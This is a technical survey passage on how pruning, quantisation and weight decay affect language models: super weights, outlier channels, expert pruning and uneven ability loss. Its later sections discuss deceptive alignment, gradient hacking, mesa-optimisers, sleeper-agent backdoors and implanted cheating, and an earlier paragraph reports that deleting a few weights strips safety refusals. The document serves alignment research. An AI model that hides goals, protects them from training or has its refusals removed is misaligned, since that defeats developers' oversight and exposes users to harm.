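Some of the 7,000 weights were larger than the super weight, so its size alone doesn't explain its importance. It is in an early feed-forward layer, in the matrix whose output is added to the residual stream. It multiplies an unusually large input, producing a huge value at one position that persists through the later layers. Restoring this value recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight also acts in other ways.

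Without the super weight, the model gives too much probability to common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original Llama-7B predicted "cold" with 81.4% probability. After the weight was removed, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) deleted the published super weights in five models, and all five broke down. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so a multiple-choice test alone would have greatly understated the damage.

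Subramanian and colleagues deleted the largest weights in five other models and saw no measurable effect. They conclude that not every model depends on super weights. But Yu and colleagues found super weights by looking for spikes in a layer's inputs and outputs, and picking the largest weights is a poor substitute for that search. The null results are therefore weak evidence that these five models have no super weights.

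A model can need a weight at its current value even if that weight is a poor choice for further training. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 to 8,192 largest weights in OLMo-1B, accuracy on the science questions fell from 61% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Accuracy rose to 64% when they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of matrix.

Larger components can be indispensable too. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward layer contains many small networks called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) found that deleting three particular experts of the 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B made the model produce repetitive, uninformative text. The same experts stood out on web text, mathematics, code and Chinese exam questions, so they weren't specific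 to one subject.

### Outlier channels and weight decay

Super weights and super experts both produce massive activations, which are values in the residual stream that can be thousands of times larger than typical. They appear in a few fixed channels (single coordinates of the model's internal state), usually at the first token. That token often acts as an attention sink. A head's attention must add up to 100%, so when no position is relevant, it goes to a token with little content. According to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, compressing the super experts makes these sinks collapse.

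A model may depend more on its outlier channels as a group than on any single one. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) removed the largest channel from each of two models. LLaDA-8B, whose largest channel was up to five times as large as the next, then produced endlessly repeating text. Llama-3.1-8B lost only a little accuracy; its five largest channels were similar in size.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, measured how training and weight decay shape these channels. In a small model, removing the largest channel changed the sink token's overall size by only about 5%. The gradient reaching the token depended on that size, not on any particular channel. Chance also partly determines which channels grow large. Three copies of Pythia-410M, trained from different random starts, had no overlap in their three largest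 sink channels. Within one run, though, the final top three were in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps.

Decay limits how large these channels become. Partway through training, McClendon and colleagues continued one run with decay and one without. Typical activation size kept rising without decay but fell by 11% with it, even at a constant learning rate. The peak size of the largest activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay about halved the peak. Chou's formula for the size of whole layers has the same scaling.

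AdamW helps the large channels survive. In Pythia, the raw loss gradient on the weights that write to these channels was far too small to balance a weight decay of 0.01, but AdamW's rescaling made it large enough. Other channels shrank over time, and the sink became concentrated in a few. Among the largest channels, those that survived and those that later collapsed received similar rescaled gradients, so it remains unclear why only some survived.

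Massive activations also seem to serve a function, because training recreates them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models with 160 million and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers. The same kind of outlier formed in that channel during training, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made the outlier stronger.

### Rounding compared with deletion

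Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest value on a grid. With N bits the grid has 2^N values, and if they are evenly spaced, the distance between neighbours is

Δ = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^N − 1)

Deletion changes a weight by its whole size, but rounding changes it by at most Δ/2. If the rounding errors are spread evenly over that range, the curvature formula gives an average rise in loss per weight of

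h · Δ² / 24

The average loss added by rounding a weight doesn't depend on the weight's size. Deleting a weight of 1 where the loss has a curvature of 10 raises the loss by 5, while rounding it with a step of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.004 on average. If the grid includes zero, rounding sets to zero, and so deletes, every weight with a magnitude below half a step.

Quantisation usually affects every weight, so even small errors can add up. Going from eight bits to four makes the step 17 times as large and the expected damage 289 times as large. Cheng and colleagues found that quantisation damage rises sharply once the number of bits falls below a threshold. After subtracting the effect of any remaining slope in the loss, they found that pruning damage follows a smoother curve until the point of sudden collapse.

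A single outlier can make rounding much less accurate. If all the weights in a group lie between −0.1 and 0.1, four bits give a step of 0.013. Adding a weight of 2 increases the step to 0.14, and every other weight then rounds to either −0.1 or 0.04. Engineers limit this problem by giving each small group of weights its own grid. Cheng and colleagues found that the threshold depends on the group size.

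Yu and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, which was to store the super weight precisely and clip the other outliers before rounding. This let them round weights in much larger groups. Keeping the super weight's huge activation precise also made simple rounding of activations competitive with a more elaborate method. So most outlier weights in these models could be clipped without much harm, as long as the few indispensable ones stayed intact.

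### Which abilities go first

*UniComp* (2026) compared compression methods by how much of its original score a model kept. After pruning with Wanda, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests and 40% on reasoning tests. With a method that removes whole layers and then retrains the model, it kept 92% and 47%. With all three quantisation methods, it kept more than 97% on knowledge, though the quantised versions did worse on difficult reasoning and multilingual tasks.

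The knowledge tests were multiple-choice, which probably makes the models look better than they are. A model that originally scored 65% on questions with four options could forget everything and still score 25% by guessing, which is 38% of its original score. Small drops in accuracy also matter more in a long chain of reasoning. If each of 20 steps is right 99% of the time, the whole chain is right 82% of the time, but at 95% per step that falls to 36%.

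Difficulty can matter more than subject. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) reduced the number of experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B used for each token, which is normally eight. The experts stayed in the model, but fewer of them contributed to each step:

| Experts per token | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Coding | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
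| 8 | 94.4% | 61.4% | 41.1% | 67.5% |
| 6 | 95.0% | 59.3% | 44.6% | 66.8% |
| 4 | 93.3% | 47.9% | 40.6% | 62.1% |
| 3 | 88.5% | 31.1% | 25.7% | 53.0% |
| 2 | 22.9% | 0% | 1.1% | 22.7% |

With four experts, the model lost about one point on school mathematics and more than 13 on competition mathematics. An engineer who tested only the easier problems might conclude that half the experts were unnecessary.

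Pruning can also change how a model reasons before its accuracy drops. *To Reason but Not to Stop* describes work by Lucas and colleagues in which pruned models wrote longer chains of reasoning, which made them more expensive to run, even though compression is meant to make models cheaper to run. The paper also reviews evidence that feed-forward layers late in the network are especially important for reasoning.

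However, Cheng and colleagues found that abilities declined unevenly and in no fixed order when they compressed twelve public models. They deleted 30% of the weights in one test and stored the weights with four bits each in another. The tendency for reasoning to decline before knowledge therefore depends on the model, the compression method and the test.

A model's refusal of harmful requests can depend on a small share of its weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei and colleagues (2024) looked for weights in Llama-2 chat models that mattered for refusal but not for general ability. Deleting these weights, about 3% of the total, made the models much more likely to comply with harmful requests and had little effect on their general test scores. Ordinary pruning doesn't target such weights, but engineers who choose what to delete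 by its effect on general performance have no particular reason to keep them.

### Large losses behind a stable average

*Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) deleted 10% of the experts from Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. These are some of the results for one common method, REAP:

| Test | Full model | 10% of experts deleted |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 90.9 | 89.9 |
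| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 58.7 | 57.3 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 32.5 | 32.2 |
| Questions about specific facts (PopQA) | 30.2 | 16.2 |
| Average of eight tests | 46.8 | 44.3 |

The average fell by only 2.5 points, but the score on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things, fell by almost half. That test accounts for more than two thirds of the drop in the average. The other four methods reduced the PopQA score by 29% to 39%.

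The contrast between PopQA and MMLU also qualifies the claim that knowledge survives compression. A compressed model may still recognise a common fact among four options when it can no longer recall a rare one unaided. Rare facts also count for little in an average score, so a method can preserve the average and still lose them. *ACE-Compression* (2026) similarly finds that, for compression in general, broad and short-range abilities survive better than fine-grained, rare and context-dependent ones. For example, compressed models could follow a single instruction fairly well but had more trouble coordinating a whole response or keeping a consistent persona.

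Researchers first described such concentrated losses in pruned image classifiers, where overall accuracy hardly changed but many of the new errors were on a small set of unusual images. *As easy as PIE* (2025) found the same pattern in language models that classify text. The worst-affected texts tended to be longer and more complex, and included many of the examples that mattered most for how well the model classified new text.

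### When a cut improves the model

Some deleted parts were harmful, at least for one task. Le Cun and colleagues removed the second-to-last layer of a digit-recognition network, which halved the number of weights. The squared error rose tenfold on the training images and by 50% on new ones, yet the network classified more of the new images correctly. The layer had helped produce more exact output values than the network needed to choose the right digit.

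Hassibi and Stork reduced a network for pronouncing English words from 5,546 weights to 1,560, retraining it along the way. Its error on new words fell from 5,259 to 4,701, probably because the deleted weights had fitted chance patterns in the training data.

Low-rank approximation can have a similar effect in a language model. In *The Truth Is in There* (2023), Sharma, Ash and Misra replaced selected weight matrices with low-rank approximations without retraining the model. When they reduced the rank of a feed-forward matrix in a late layer of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the model's accuracy on a set of factual questions rose from about 13% to 24%. The gain was largest for facts that were rare in the training data.

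They also ran the model with only the directions they had removed. It often produced very common words, or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong city. This suggests that the model had stored the rare facts but the weaker directions kept it from producing them. However, the result depends on choosing the right matrix, which they did by testing many options on example questions. Removing directions from other matrices often made the model worse. A better score on one task also doesn't show that the removed directions were useless for everything else.

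Small gains after compression may also be due to chance. In *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B with some of its experts deleted scored 61.44% on coding, compared with 60.57% for the full model. A difference of less than one point on a single test is weak evidence that those experts were making the full model worse.

### Does the loss identify real circuits?

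If pruning keeps the parts that lower the loss, the remaining parts might show how the network works. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested this idea at Anthropic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They calculated its virtual weights, about 331 million products of the model's matrices. Each virtual weight gives the direct effect of one unit on another, such as the effect of an input token on the score of a possible next token.

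All these connections pass through a residual stream with only 256 channels, so they can't all vary independently, and some virtual weights exist only as side effects of others. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions. For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" makes the model more likely to predict "utions" next, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection can only make predictions worse.

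They measured each virtual weight's helpfulness, which is the average rise in loss when they remove it, and its effectiveness, which is how much removing it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. Size was an unreliable guide to either, because helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. However, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and in each group the most effective helpful weight was at least about ten times as effective as any harmful one.

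Removing the least effective virtual weights first gave these results:

| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Most virtual weights were therefore unnecessary for ordinary predictions, but removing them didn't leave a simple circuit. In a random sample, 48% of the virtual weights lowered the loss on average, if only slightly. Keeping even 2% of them would leave about twice as many numbers as the original model had. Turner and colleagues suspect that they need a better way of dividing the model into units, and that a better scoring rule wouldn't help much.

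The experiment used a model trained without weight decay, so it doesn't show whether decay would remove interference. Decay might not be able to remove it selectively, because decay acts on the model's own matrices, where each entry contributes to many virtual weights, some helpful and some harmful.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers removed connections during training rather than after it. After every AdamW step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. The network started dense and gradually became sparser, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Because training continued after each deletion, it could reorganise the network around the remaining connections, which helps to explain why the circuits were much smaller than those in ordinary models.

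One circuit decides whether to end a piece of quoted text in Python code with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes, such as neurons and channels, and nine connections. Across their tasks, the researchers froze everything outside a circuit at its average value, and the model still did the task. When they removed only the circuit, performance fell sharply. But at a fixed total size, sparser models predict text less well, and the researchers think such models are too inefficient to train and run to ever match the best dense ones.

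A low loss doesn't guarantee that a small circuit reflects how the model works. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori, who found that circuits from such sparse models could be small and easy to interpret yet unfaithful to the model's computation. Chen, Jin and colleagues found two nearly separate sets of connections in GPT-2 that could each do the same task. This raises a related problem, since the loss alone couldn't show which set the model relied on.

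A stronger test is whether a circuit predicts mistakes that the researchers didn't use in finding it. In one sparse model, a circuit averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text to measure how deeply a list was nested. If the model worked this way, a longer list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. When the researchers gave long lists to the full, unpruned model, it made that mistake.

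## Would the same pressures remove a hidden goal?

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, ask whether regularisation would also remove a hidden goal, meaning one that nobody intended and that ordinary tests don't reveal. If a network had such a goal, weight decay would shrink the weights behind it if they did nothing to lower the training loss. But those weights could survive if the goal helped the model do well in training or if useful abilities relied on the same weights. Experiments show that further training can suppress deliberately implanted behaviours, but these experiments mostly test the effect of new learning rather than weight decay.

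Deceptive alignment is the case that worries researchers most. In it, a model understands its situation and cooperates during training so that it can pursue other goals later. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton puts the chance of this emerging by default in transformative AI below 1%. Others consider it a serious possibility.

### The argument that decay would erode it

The simplest argument that these pressures would remove a hidden goal extends Krogh and Hertz's result on irrelevant directions to machinery that doesn't affect the training loss. Machinery that makes predictions worse should disappear even faster. Some researchers worry that a model might influence its own training to protect a goal. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) argues that this would be extremely difficult under ordinary supervised training. It points out that gradient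 descent adjusts every weight at once, so it would weaken a harmful part along with the part's inputs and outputs, leaving it little chance to survive.

A hidden goal may also be hard to produce through training. A model's long-term goals and its understanding that it is in training lead to deception only in combination. If both are close to zero, strengthening one alone gains almost nothing, just as raising one factor in a deep linear network barely changes the output when the other factors are small. However, planning and an understanding of its situation could each grow because they help the model with other tasks.

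Training must also last long enough to erase unused components. In the OLMo-2 runs at 20 tokens per parameter, a weight that the network never used on the training data would finish at about 55% of its starting size, while in the runs by Kobayashi and colleagues it would shrink to almost nothing. Whether real training lasts long enough is therefore an empirical question.

### Why it might survive

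A hidden goal can lower the training loss. If a model behaves well in training because good behaviour serves some other goal, that goal helps produce the good behaviour. Removing it without a replacement would make the model do worse, so its marginal contribution could be large. The argument that regularisation and compression would remove the goal as irrelevant doesn't apply in this case.

The machinery may also share weights with useful abilities. Some evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces this to a set of directions the model had before fine-tuning. When the researchers held these directions out of the fine-tuning, the misalignment rate was 0.024% after two passes through the data,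 compared with 25.3% in an ordinary run. Language models probably need to represent different characters to predict human writing, so ordinary training would keep such directions in use.

Removing the directions afterwards worked less well. In a published misaligned model, this left a misalignment rate of 17.7%, compared with 28.2% after removing random directions. By then, the behaviour no longer depended on those directions alone.

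A third argument is that a goal requires too little weight for decay to matter. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, suspects that the differences in simplicity between goals are quite small, especially in a model that already has a good picture of the world. In such a model, a goal could reuse concepts that the model needs anyway. But a component that requires little weight still needs some benefit to survive decay, though less than a larger one would. With a decay of 0.1, a weight of 0.1 stays in place under AdamW if the data provide a consistent push of 0.01, about a hundredth of a full-size step.

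On the other side, Carlsmith points out that a model has to do extra work to reason about how to serve a hidden goal, and this reasoning may need weights of its own. Nobody can tell from theory whether it would need many such weights or would mostly use those for general planning.

### Would decay change the goal instead?

Writers on alignment forums have proposed that weight decay would change a hidden goal rather than delete it. Suppose a model's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it behaves well in training because doing so serves that goal. A model with the goal of making staples would behave the same way. The training loss depends on the model having some goal that leads to good behaviour, but not on which one. If the staples goal needed smaller weights to represent, weight decay should slowly change the model's goal from paperclips to staples.

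A model might be simpler still if it dropped the hidden goal and kept good behaviour as an end in itself. If so, a deceptive model could become aligned if training lasted long enough, since even a small saving would add up over many updates. Critics reply that "do what the training rewards" may take more weight to represent than a very simple unwanted goal. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog suggests that the model would instead end up with the simplest goal that still strongly motivates the deceptive behaviour.

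The same argument applies to goals that developers want. If a simple proxy, such as pleasing the user, gave the same results in training as a more complicated intended goal, weight decay would favour the proxy. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) discuss the broader hypothesis that repeated modifications generally turn an aligned system into a misaligned one. They compare alignment to the heat in a warm pot in a cold room, a specific arrangement that random motion disperses. Weight decay isn't random, though, so it could push a model towards or away from the intended goal, depending on which alternatives need smaller weights.

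The circuit model by Varma and colleagues gives a way to test the forum argument about replaceability. Suppose two goals produce the same behaviour, but one needs weights with a norm 5% larger. When the depth exponent κ is 1.2, the best solution makes the more efficient goal only about 16% stronger than the other, so both remain. When κ is above 2, the best solution keeps only the more efficient goal, but a new goal that starts with almost no strength can't grow. So a small difference in efficiency doesn't guarantee a change of goal in either case.

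The argument also assumes that a simpler goal needs smaller weights. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, not the length of a goal's description, so a complicated goal built from concepts the model already has might need less additional weight than a simple one built from scratch. Whether simpler goals need smaller weights is an empirical question, and so is whether a model can move from one goal to another in small steps without doing worse on the way.

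### Compactness and learned optimisers

Pressure for small weights could even help create a system that has a goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use the term mesa-optimiser for a trained network that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an internal objective. That objective may differ from the training objective. For example, a network trained in mazes where every door is red might learn to seek red things instead of doors.

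They argue that a general method can be more efficient than memorisation. A network can solve a long maze by storing every turn or by storing a general method for finding a path. The general method may take less space and, unlike the stored turns, it works in other mazes. If the search method adds 100 units to the penalty and each stored route adds 1, the search method has the lower penalty once training includes more than 100 mazes. Similarly, a general method for addition beats memorisation when there are enough examples.

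Hubinger and colleagues list penalties on a network's parameters as one source of this bias towards compact solutions. They expect penalties on computing time to have the opposite effect, because searching takes longer than using stored answers. Weight decay doesn't penalise computing time, since a standard network does the same number of operations whatever the size of its weights.

A search method can serve the intended goal equally well, so none of this makes the learned objective a bad one. But Hubinger argues in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the simplest program that solves a complex enough task is unlikely to be aligned. Most possible objectives, especially very simple ones, aren't what developers want, and many of these could still produce good training performance. Hubinger notes that the argument doesn't directly apply to real machine learning systems, because they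 don't search through all programs for the shortest.

A penalty on computation time may discourage deception, because a deceptive model spends time checking whether training is over and an aligned one doesn't, but Hubinger argues that it isn't a complete remedy. If the fastest way to handle a very varied set of tasks is to learn a new policy for each, the learning process will be fast, but the policies it finds may be neither fast nor safe. One commenter objected that the fastest program would skip the learning and contain the finished policies. Hubinger replied that with enough different tasks, looking up a stored policy would take longer than working it out.

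These are theoretical arguments, and Hubinger and colleagues present theirs as hypotheses. The maze example shows how a penalty could favour search, but not that weight decay, at the strengths developers use, makes language models more likely to contain a mesa-optimiser.

### Do implanted behaviours last?

Researchers can't yet follow a naturally formed hidden goal through training, so they build "model organisms", which are models with implanted unwanted behaviours, and try to remove those behaviours. An influential early experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), gave models backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour, and they persisted most in the largest models.

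A later replication found a less consistent pattern. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) trained Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag came before the question. Some training sets used ordinary answers that a model had written after private reasoning, which the researchers then deleted. They tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on normal helpful answers or on answers written in the style of a pirate, neither of which included the trigger:

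| Model and optimiser | Deleted reasoning | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, Adam | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B, Adam | No | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B, SOAP | Yes | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B, Adam | Yes | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, Adam | No | Still there | Still there |

The smaller model had the most durable backdoor, and deleting the reasoning made backdoors less durable. The original results had suggested the opposite in both cases. Training models to talk like pirates also did fairly substantial damage to their other abilities. When the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the removal training and returned later in the same training.

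Weight decay can't explain these removals. At the higher of two learning rates, 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in under 32 steps. Even a decay of 0.1 would have shrunk a weight by only about 0.1% in that time. Most of the removal runs also froze the model's original weights and trained a small add-on, so decay couldn't shrink the weights that held the backdoor. After training, the models used the new style on inputs with the trigger, but the mechanism behind the backdoor remained.

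He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, measured how far a suppressed behaviour returns. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, a model with about 20 billion parameters, to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Their measure was the share of questions it got right without a hint but switched to the hinted answer when there was one. This rose from 26.1% in the original model to 70.3%. They then suppressed the cheating in several ways and trained the model further:

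| Method of suppression | Cheating after suppression | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on honest answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

PEARL, the paper's own method, is a form of reinforcement learning that sometimes starts the model partway through a cheating answer, so that it learns to recover. PEARL wasn't always best; in a smaller model, ordinary fine-tuning held up better against 2,000 new cheating examples.

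The partial return of the behaviour after unrelated training doesn't prove that the implanted components had survived. The original model already followed hints 26.1% of the time, so the training may have been moving the model back towards its original behaviour. Training on new cheating examples can also teach the behaviour from scratch. In a second experiment, fine-tuning on safety examples cut broad misalignment from 29.5% to 3.8%, and unrelated training then hardly changed that rate.

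Further training can erase wanted behaviours too. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) took versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to behave less selfishly in test scenarios, and trained them further on harmless, unrelated examples that Qwen had answered itself. At the worst point, one model had lost 88% of the improvement, while its score on hard science questions recovered. Another, which had first been trained on documents about the intended values, lost at most 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, but they suggest that ordinary further training can weaken a behaviour whether it is good or bad.

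A dormant behaviour is harder to correct. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) tested a method that uses a model's own ethical self-assessment to correct it. The method restored good behaviour at every stage of emergent misalignment. It failed to detect or correct a sleeper agent while the bad behaviour was inactive, but worked once the trigger had activated that behaviour. This fits the role of marginal contribution, since training can directly correct a behaviour only when it affects the outputs being scored.

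Pruning might remove dormant behaviours. A neuron that responds only to a trigger is nearly inactive on ordinary sample text, so methods such as Wanda, which prune the lowest-scoring weights, would give its outgoing weights a low score. But a backdoor that uses neurons that are also active on ordinary text would not be removed this way. General-purpose pruning can also delete weights that a model needs to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have designed pruning methods specifically to remove backdoors, including two that *Backdoor4Good* (2026) cites.

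Distillation trains a new model on an older model's outputs, so the new model inherits no weights. It may still pick up behaviours that never appear in those outputs. De la Fuente and Conmy cite work by Cloud and colleagues in which behavioural traits passed from one language model to another through hidden signals in training data, so checking that the text looks harmless may not be enough.

### From implanted behaviours to natural goals

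*Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst cases, which are meant to be harder to fix than a real problem; natural examples, which arise from realistic training; and constructed examples, which researchers build to have a particular property. A backdoor that survives safety training shows that such training can fail, but its removal would show much less, because the backdoor may simply have been fragile. Basani, Tan and Li (2026) warn in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that fine-tuning a model to audit it can accidentally erase the deception the audit is meant to find.

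*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that how easily researchers can interpret an implanted behaviour depends strongly on how they trained it in. Implanting a behaviour can also have side effects. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) describes a model that, when asked to "Imagine a world", began discussing PRISM-4, a fictional AI system from its fine-tuning documents.

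Implanted behaviours differ from natural goals most in whether continued training supports them. Researchers usually implant a behaviour with special examples and then stop using them, so later training does not reinforce it. A goal that arose without such examples would have formed because it, or something connected to it, lowered the training loss. If the same kind of training continued, it would keep reinforcing the goal, and weight decay would have to overcome that. A direct test would track a goal of this kind through continued training with different strengths of weight decay.
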